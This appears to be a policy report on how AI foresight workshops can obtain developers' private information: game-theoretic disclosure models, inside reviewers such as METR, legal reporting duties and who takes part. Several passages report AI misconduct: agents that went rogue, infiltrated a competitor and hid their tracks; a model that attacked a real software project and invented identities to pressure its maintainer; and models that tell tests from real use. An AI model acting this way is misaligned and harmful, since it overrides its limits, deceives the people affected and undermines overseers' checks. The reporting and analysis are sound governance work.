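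Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not attributing the oil companies' motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks. The leaders of several labs also warn the public about catastrophe, whereas the oil companies played down the danger. The general danger of AI is public knowledge, but the companies keep private the details of their scenarios and what they plan to do politically if one comes true.

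### When nobody can check what a developer says

Economists have studied how much one party can learn from another that knows more but wants something different. One of their models applies to claims that nobody can check, and another to results that a developer can prove but may prefer to withhold. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In a simple version, the risk of a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. A regulator chooses how strict to be on the same scale, and wants strictness to equal risk. The developer wants it lower by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between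 the actual strictness and the strictness it wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Both sides know these rules, including the value of b.

An exact report will not be credible. Suppose b is 0.05 and the regulator believes whatever figure it hears. A developer whose model has a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55 and get the strictness it wanted. The regulator would learn to add 0.05 to every figure, the developer would lower its reports further, and the figures would become meaningless.

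Vague reports can remain credible because a developer that can only choose between broad bands cannot understate the risk slightly. If the regulator hears only which band the risk is in, its best response is to set strictness to suit the middle of that band. Reporting a lower band might therefore make the rules looser than even the developer wants.

The bands are stable only if a developer whose risk lies exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Otherwise, developers just to one side of the boundary would gain by naming the wrong band. Let the lower band have length L and the upper band length U. Their midpoints lie L/2 below the boundary and U/2 above it, so the point halfway between them is (U − L)/4 above the boundary. The developer's preferred strictness is b below the boundary, and it is indifferent only if these two points coincide. This gives (U −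 L)/4 = −b, or

U = L − 4b.

So each band must be shorter than the one below it by 4b. At b = 0.05 the difference is 0.2. Three bands have lengths L, L − 0.2 and L − 0.4, which must add up to 1, so L is 1.6/3, or about 0.533, and the boundaries are at about 0.533 and 0.867. With four bands, the same calculation gives the top band a length of −0.05, which is impossible, so at most three messages are credible. *Cheap Talk*, a 2017 lecture by the Columbia economist Mark Dean, works through the same case with slightly different notation.

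The three messages amount to "low", "high" and "very high", and the regulator responds to them with a strictness of about 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93. "Low" covers more than half the scale, while "very high" covers only about an eighth of it. When a party wants lighter rules, its warnings are therefore fairly precise compared with its vague reassurances. Workshop participants should learn more from a lab that says its model is dangerous than from one that says its model is safe.

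At b = 0.05, even three vague messages remove about four-fifths of the average loss the regulator would suffer if it knew nothing. At b = 0.1, only two messages are credible, with the boundary between them at 0.7. At b = 0.2, there are still two, but the boundary is at 0.9 and they remove only about a quarter of the loss. Once b reaches 0.25, a second band would have to be shorter than the first by the length of the whole scale, so no message is informative and the regulator can do no better than set strictness at 0.5 whatever the developer says.

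Sobel and Crawford showed more generally that the regulator does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both settle on the most informative set of messages. They might not, because, as Dean points out, there is always another stable outcome in which the developer sends random messages and the regulator ignores them.

The gap between the parties depends on the subject as well as on the company. A lab and a government both badly want to keep foreign spies from stealing a model, so b is probably small when they discuss security. It is likely much larger when they discuss whether to delay a profitable launch by six months. A convenor could reasonably accept a developer's word on security and look for other evidence on the delay.

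### When a developer can prove a result or withhold it

A developer can often prove what it says, for example by showing a signed report from an outside tester. It then cannot lie about the result, but it can withhold it. Suppose safety results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest, and the developer wants the regulator's estimate of safety to be as high as possible.

If everyone knows that the developer has a result, it cannot hide a bad one for long by staying silent. Suppose that only developers with results above 0.8 publish. The average among those that stay silent is then 0.4, so any developer with a result between 0.4 and 0.8 would look better by publishing. Once they do, the average among the rest falls to 0.2, and more have reason to publish. This continues until all but the developer with the worst result have published, a process economists call unravelling.

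In practice, companies withhold a good deal of information. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, offered an explanation in 1985, which Kevin Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Dye assumed that a company might not have a result and could not prove that it had none. A silent developer might then be hiding bad news or might not have run the test.

Let p be the probability that the developer has a result, and t the result below which it stays silent. Two groups of developers are silent. A share 1 − p have no result, and the regulator's best guess for them is the overall average, 1/2. A share pt are hiding results between 0 and t, which average t/2. A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing it and staying silent, so t has to equal the average over both groups:

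t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

If the developer has a result half the time (p = 0.5), it withholds any result below 0.41. At p = 0.8 the threshold is 0.31, and it falls towards zero as p approaches 1. A developer that is more likely to have run the test withholds a smaller range of results, but its silence is more likely to mean that it is hiding one. About 29 per cent of silent developers are hiding a result at p = 0.5, compared with about 55 per cent at p = 0.8.

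The model suits questions that a lab may or may not have studied, such as whether its chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier. It is less suited to standard tests of whether an AI model helps with cyberattacks, because everyone assumes that a leading lab has run them. Smith suggests that when a company clearly has the information, the harm it would suffer from disclosure better explains its silence. Publishing might show competitors how an AI model works or attackers where it is weak. If this harm is equivalent to losing c on the safety scale, the developer stays silent unless its result beats the average among silent developers by at least c. If results are evenly spread, it withholds everything below 2c. For example, if c is 0.1, it withholds every result below 0.2, even if everyone knows that the test took place.

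Outsiders usually cannot measure the harm that disclosing information would do, so a company can exaggerate it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal article about automated decisions, makes the related argument that companies can use trade secrecy, or the fear that people will game a system, to cover behaviour that harms the public. A lab at a workshop might decline to share a test result for genuine security reasons or use security as a pretext, and the other participants would hear the same explanation in both cases.

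The models also assume that regulators draw the right conclusion from silence, but people often do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. A two-day workshop provides almost no such feedback, so participants may go home believing that a subject the lab never raised was not a problem.

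Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news about a company from another source. If the company then releases information showing that things are less bad than feared, it reveals that it had been holding this information back. Similarly, if a university team published an alarming result about a model and the developer responded the next day with a milder result from a test run four months earlier, officials would learn that the developer had withheld that result, as well as what it showed about the model.

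### What the models leave out

Real statements usually fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as two extremes of a continuum. A lab's policy director who misleads regulators may or may not be found out, and may dislike lying in any case. The risk of being caught and the dislike of lying are both reasons to be truthful that the cheap talk model leaves out.

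Developers also learn over time. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to a company that may receive a second piece of information later, such as a drug company awaiting trial results. The company has to consider what it might learn next before it reveals what it already knows. A lab with a mediocre result in March and a better test due in April could have a reason to say nothing at a workshop held between the two.

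Reputation can make bad news worth disclosing. Smith notes that managers often publish it, more often than disclosure models can explain, perhaps because they want to be seen as forthcoming or fear lawsuits. In September 2026, according to Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026), OpenAI described how its own agents had gone rogue, infiltrated a competitor and covered their tracks, in the same week that it released a new model. A company that cared only about the next regulator's opinion would have had little reason to publish that. But outsiders cannot tell from one frank account how many others stayed private. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that even firms with a legal duty to disclose weigh the benefit of silence against the penalty for being caught.

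Both models have a single informed party, but an exercise might include several labs. If one lab claims that nobody could build a certain system before 2029, a competitor that has nearly built it can object. Competitors also have a reason to expose each other's weak security, since stricter rules for one lab help the others. They have less reason to correct a reassurance that benefits them all, so a convenor who invites three labs that want light regulation may hear the same optimistic account from all of them.

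Employees can contradict their employers too. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about the technology, and that some had resigned in protest. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, later wrote that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). A company that expects its staff to speak out has less to gain from misleading people. However, people who leave a lab usually bring their judgement rather than its test data, and outsiders may find that judgement as hard to check as the company's.

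The most important omission is probably that developers do not fully understand their own models. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in training, or give strong numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harm. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a developer's own tests can miss a dangerous capability. A lab could tell a workshop exactly what it believes about a model's risk and still be badly wrong. And because developers often really don't know, those that are hiding something can plausibly claim ignorance, as in Dye's model.

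Other people sometimes know more than the developer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that had done well on standard tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Staff at a hospital that uses such a model may have seen failures that its developers never thought to test for.

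## Ways to bring developers' information into an exercise

A convenor writing a scenario for 2027 needs to know how fast AI is likely to improve before then, and the people with the best evidence work for developers. The convenor can ask them in confidence, poll them anonymously, rely on a reviewer with access to the company, or use information that companies give governments or must publish by law. Developers have tried most of these methods in some form, but rarely for a foresight exercise.

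### Private discussion

Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was present. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the private talks behind the Dumfries House Principles, sets out its own version in *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the programme for a three-day conference. Participants speak in a personal capacity, and nobody records the discussion. Afterwards they may use the substance but may not identify speakers to anyone who was absent. This version is stricter about conversations outside the formal sessions, which it also covers, but its wording does not make the guest list secret.

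Both rules protect the speaker more than the information. A safety researcher can admit that the last round of tests was rushed without being quoted by name in a newspaper. But if the researcher mentions that the next model can find software flaws without help, a competitor at the table may change its plans. Neither rule releases employees from their contracts, so lab staff have good reason to share their opinions more freely than facts.

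Statements made in confidence are also no easier to check. Speakers may even find it safer to give false reassurances in private, because nobody can quote them later. Private discussion is probably most useful for finding out which questions to investigate by other means.

### Anonymous estimates

In a Delphi study, a convenor could ask each lab when it expects a model to be able to run a week-long cyberattack unaided. If the convenor keeps a confidential record of which lab gave which answer, it could later score the answers and learn whose estimates deserve more weight next time.

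Anonymity gives developers little protection when only a few firms take part. Suppose three labs answer 12, 18 and 30 months, and the convenor publishes the average, 20. The lab that answered 12 can work out that the other two answers add up to 48. If it has heard that one rival expects 18 months, it knows that the other said 30. Publishing the median would be no safer, since the median of three answers is one lab's exact figure. Adding forty academics to the panel would hide the labs' answers, but it would also obscure the information they contain. Broad bands, such as "within two years", protect the labs better and may be precise enough for a scenario.

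Inside knowledge does not guarantee a good estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system in October 2026, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was studying the company at the time, treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual speed gains don't show how much faster the company works as a whole. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

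Outsiders had guessed too low. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Averaging the employees' and outsiders' estimates would not have solved the problem, because the employees were estimating their own productivity and the outsiders AI progress. A convenor would have to define what is being estimated much more carefully than a quick poll does.

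### A reviewer inside the company

An independent reviewer can examine the evidence directly. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. Anthropic (2025) had redacted text that could help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit, but had shown METR everything it removed. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Reviews have also led to corrections. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

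METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, show how outside reviewers' conclusions can depend on access to a developer's internal information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither, and they kept their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) had been low in July. They credited this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence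 suggested.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers spent about 11 weeks examining company data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews, though Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also concluded that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

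Access to unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up. The technical documentation for one of Anthropic's public models had given a figure of 1.7 times, while METR calculated 1.9 once it included models that the company had not yet released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, whose wording also differed. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

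METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A convenor who relied on the public report in August would probably have written a scenario in which AI development moved too slowly.

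Readers of METR's assessment cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason if fast progress is dangerous, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

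The reviewer's independence is also limited. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A reviewer that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

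The terms for outside evaluators have since improved in some respects. In October 2026 CNA reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish.

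OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes one of them, Apollo Research, on its terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the use of candid interviews, which are one of the main reasons to place assessors inside a company. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

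### Reports to governments

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Mulani and Whittlestone described a "foresight gap" in which the British government could not anticipate new AI capabilities and so could not prepare for them. They proposed that labs voluntarily send a small government unit "training run reports" on computing power and the results of capability tests. Labs would report before, during and after training, ideally giving at least a month's notice before training began and another month's before release. The unit's experts would pass on recommendations to the rest of government but keep the full reports to themselves.

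Three labs had just promised Britain early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access could not replace reports. The government lacked the skills to run some tests, some facts do not show up when someone uses a model, and a report can arrive before the model is finished. They also warned that reports might leak and that labs might stop running tests that could produce bad news. To reduce the second risk, they suggested promising the labs that officials would use the information only in specified ways, and perhaps protecting the labs from liability.

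Britain has since put most of its effort into testing models. Its AI Security Institute works with labs on a voluntary basis and can study systems that most outsiders cannot use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, during a July 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute and Anthropic published their findings three months later. A convenor could use such a case in a scenario, but tests of existing models reveal little about what a company will train next, and there is no public sign that Britain receives the routine reports that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted.

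In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and a related model. It lifted the controls at the end of June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A lab deciding whether to volunteer an alarming test result now has to consider that the government may take its product off the market. Mulani and Whittlestone had worried about this kind of disincentive.

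Thirty days is also a short time for foresight, since a ministry would struggle to plan a workshop in that period, let alone change a policy. Outsiders know little about what the framework has produced, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials who have seen a lab's results could still attend an exercise and steer the group away from a false premise, but they may be no freer than the lab's employees to explain why.

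### Legal duties to publish and report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of them, which should give convenors a better source of realistic crises than they have now.

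SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. As worded, the ban could cover what a lab's representative tells a workshop, so the lab could be penalized for a false reassurance. Enforcement would be difficult if participants could not reveal who had said what, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the largest labs. Congress could also override the law. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill in 2026 that would have displaced significant parts of state law.

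Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies that follow the code send full risk reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, so officials learn much more than the public.

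A convenor can use a developer's published framework in a tabletop exercise, so that someone playing a chief executive can start from what the company has promised to do when a test goes badly. Duties to report incidents are less helpful than they seem. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, where most of the definitions require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Even if it had counted, the report would have gone to California's government instead of Australia's.

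### Competition law and the use of an intermediary

Competition law is relevant to an exercise that includes several labs, because it brings competitors together to discuss the future. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, rivals can break the law by exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as planned prices or launch dates, even without signing an agreement. In the *T-Mobile Netherlands* case (2009), which concerned five mobile operators that had discussed dealers' pay, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting can be enough.

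Sharing a warning that a certain training method makes models deceptive is unlikely to raise concerns under competition law, because it does not help competitors divide the market. Backcasting is riskier. A group that works back from a safe 2030 may conclude that all labs should delay their next model by six months, and an agreement between rivals to hold back a product could be illegal even if their motive is safety. Convenors should therefore have a competition lawyer check the agenda, and should refer proposals for a joint delay to governments, which can make a rule that binds everyone.

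An intermediary can help by collecting each lab's information separately and passing on only a combined result. In 1996 guidance on health care, American regulators considered it safe for hospitals to take part in surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, none accounted for more than a quarter of it, and nobody could identify an individual provider's figures. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, so it no longer offers protection. Its conditions would also be hard to apply to frontier AI, where there may not be five comparable firms and three-month-old data may describe the previous model. Using an intermediary is not a complete defence, since rivals can collude through a third party.

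METR tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when four companies gave it non-public information for a joint publication. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could redact or anonymise their own information. They could also withdraw without public disclosure before approving the use of their information. This option probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also meant that a company with bad results could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part.

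### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who learns what | What anyone can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private discussion | Participants hear opinions and some facts | Nothing, unless other evidence turns up | Protects the speaker but lets rivals use the information |
| Anonymous Delphi | Participants see a range of estimates | Accuracy, once the predicted date arrives | Few firms, so rivals may identify the answers |
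| Inside reviewer | The reviewer sees internal data and the public reads conclusions | The reviewer checks the company, but outsiders can check little | The company chooses the reviewer and can redact evidence |
| Reports to government | A few officials see results or test models | Officials can run their own tests | Labs may fear the consequences, and the public sees little |
| Legal duties | The public sees frameworks and officials receive incident reports | Whether the company published and kept to its framework | Narrow definitions, and little underlying data |

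A reviewer inside the company has the best chance of correcting a false premise before a workshop begins. But the more the company shares in confidence, the more the group's conclusions depend on evidence that nobody outside the group can examine. A union that was not invited, for example, would have to trust both the reviewer's judgement and the group's.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is a poor basis for safety rules. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders cannot yet rely on opaque judgement about the risk of losing control of AI, because the science is young and has no settled methods for measuring that risk. An auditor's signature on a company's accounts is useful partly because accounting rules limit what the auditor can reasonably conclude. No comparable rules limit METR, which acknowledges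 that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reviewer might have reached a different view.

Full publication would solve that problem, but it would give competitors the methods Anthropic wants to hide, and companies would probably respond by showing reviewers less. A convenor can instead give groups different amounts of information and make the gaps visible.

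### A layered design

The convenor would first list the few facts the scenario depends on. For an exercise about power grids, it might ask whether any unreleased model can break into a control system without human help, how quickly that ability is improving, and whether the lab could shut down every copy of the model within an hour. A reviewer would put the same questions to each lab and examine the evidence. The convenor should choose the questions with unions, officials and network operators, because a lab that helped choose them could leave out the awkward ones.

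Participants would then receive a summary of perhaps two pages that gives every answer as a range or as "yes", "no" or "unclear". It would distinguish what the reviewer had measured from what they had inferred or heard from staff. Everyone, including the labs' representatives, would get it at the same time, and nobody would need to see a trade secret. The labs should be able to object that a particular detail is too sensitive, but not to edit the answers.

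METR's estimate shows how such a summary could change a scenario. If AI improves at twice the old rate, a capability that would have taken 12 months to develop takes six. At 1.3 times the old rate it takes about nine, and at three times it takes four. The convenor could write "four to nine months, most likely about six" into the scenario without revealing what causes the speed-up, then ask the group whether its plan would work at both ends of the range. The summary would also have to include a warning that METR's figure covers one company and tasks that are easy to score.

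After the exercise, the public would get the summary and a list of what the labs had withheld. For each item, the list would give the type of evidence, the ground for withholding it, who made the decision, and whether it could change the conclusion. A convenor could judge redactions by their scope, justification, balance and materiality, as METR (2026) did in a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it must publish already has to describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The convenor should also name every lab it invited and any that withdrew.

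Most of these parts exist separately. Reviewers have examined internal data, published ranges, and told readers which evidence they could not discuss, and METR's pilot combined information from four rival companies. None of the exercises described so far appears to have given participants a reviewer's summary of unreleased systems, so nobody knows whether such a summary would improve their decisions. A convenor could test this by giving the summary to half the groups in a game and comparing the two halves' plans.

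The design would still depend heavily on one reviewer. A second reviewer, chosen by a government or by civil society participants, could answer one or two of the same questions from the same evidence without seeing the first reviewer's answers. If the two disagreed, participants would learn that the evidence was less clear than either answer suggested. OpenAI's four assessors do not provide this check if each examines a different subject. Legislators could also provide a check. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agrees and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Members would then at least know whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusions.

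Most convenors could not afford an 11-week investigation for a two-day workshop. They could share the cost of one summary every six months and use it in several exercises, or they could ask a reviewer already working inside a lab to answer three extra questions. The lab would have to agree to the extra questions, and if it refused, the refusal should be added to the public list.

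## Who takes part and who is left out

An exercise on frontier AI usually depends on a lab more than the lab depends on the exercise, which is partly why the lab can refuse to answer a reviewer's questions. A union or charity taking part rarely has that advantage, so a list of participants is a poor guide to who shaped the result.

### Five ways of taking part

Suppose a health ministry invites a nurses' union to a workshop on AI in hospitals. The union is present if its representative attends in person or online. It is heard if the other participants have to respond to its points, for example by explaining why they reject a proposal. It helps set the agenda if it can change the question, perhaps from how hospitals can adopt AI faster to which tasks should stay with nurses. It controls the text if it writes the report or decides which comments go into it. It has bargaining power if it can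 withdraw its support and leave the ministry with a much less useful result.

A person or organisation can have one form of influence without the others. A civil servant may not speak during a meeting but may write its conclusions. A company may influence a meeting it doesn't attend, because everyone there knows that the plan will fail without the company's support.

Four processes between 2023 and 2026 distributed these forms of influence very differently. The EU's Code of Practice and the UN's Global Dialogue are useful comparisons because they were much larger and more open than most workshops, though they were not strictly foresight exercises.

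### The Bletchley protest

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It wanted governments to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and agree how to work together on them. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said attendance would be limited because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus. The only companies invited would be those "building the most powerful models". Clifford said the aim was to scrutinise these companies, not to shut the others out.

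Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Cantwell-Corn (2023) described the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for Connected by Data, which had coordinated it with the Open Rights Group and Britain's Trades Union Congress. The signatories also objected to the summit's focus on speculative dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted it to address harms that people already suffered, such as being fired by an algorithm, and asked to take part on equal terms. One signatory, the European Trade Union Confederation, represents 45 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded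 ‘missed opportunity’*.

The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), partly supports them. It names 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides Britain's and seven international organisations, but no trade union. Lack of space is a weak explanation, since the list included techUK, which represents technology companies, and firms such as Sony that were not obviously building the most powerful models. Half of the industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Of the 28 governments, counting Britain's, three were African, and Rwanda was the only country the World Bank then classed as low-income.

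Some critics who signed the letter also attended the summit, including the AI Now Institute and parts of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) records that the government had also consulted outside groups and the public beforehand. The protest was therefore about the agenda at least as much as attendance.

Sunak had a reasonable case for the agenda. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if such risks materialised, and that only the developers were testing whether their systems were safe. A two-day meeting has to leave most subjects out, but the choice of subject also determined whose knowledge seemed relevant. If the summit had been about algorithms dismissing workers, the unions would have been essential and several of the labs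 would not have needed to attend. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that safety testing took up much of the attention at Bletchley, at the expense of deeper questions about who decides how companies develop frontier AI and who benefits from it.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, involved far more people. In July 2024, the European Commission's AI Office invited anyone eligible to apply, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session that September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model providers, companies that build on those models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The Commission later put the total at over 1,400.

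The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to write the drafts. The consultation had three rounds, with 40 workshops and more than 1,600 written submissions. If the submissions were spread evenly over the rounds, the experts had to handle more than 500 in the five weeks between the first and second drafts. Under that pressure, a participant who could explain a point in person had a considerable advantage over one who could only send a document.

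The model providers had such an opportunity, because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the experts. It did so because they were the code's "main addressees", the companies that would have to apply it. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the experts published a draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) confirms that this draft drew on the workshop as well as on an open consultation. Consulting the companies makes sense, since people drafting a rule about safety tests need to know whether anyone can carry out the tests. But it also gives the companies a chance to argue for rules that are convenient for them.

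Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies had used their access to weaken the rules. They found that 15 US companies had attended the provider workshops, while others could mostly only upvote questions and comments with emojis on an online platform (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The European Commission says that participants in the working groups could also speak and put questions to the experts. They also had two weeks to comment in writing.

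Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage through the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of separate workshops for providers. Admitting the difference and defending it would have been more convincing.

In June 2025 the campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. They alleged that consultancies helping the experts with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Tech Policy Press' commentary *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* made a more serious allegation, that a few leading US companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. If so, they could object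 to wording that the other participants had never seen.

But the companies did not get everything they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, and Meta refused to sign it. By the end of July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing, according to a working-group participant's page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon also signed (EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*).

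IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the code "Co-designed by AI stakeholders". That description overstates the stakeholders' role, because over a thousand participants were consulted but did not share in the drafting.

### A meeting without the labs in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, left the labs out of a meeting it held in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. The roughly 90 participants included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive campaigners and conservative commentators. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that they met under the Chatham House Rule and did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. Those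 who spoke to Nguyen said Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, had invited them.

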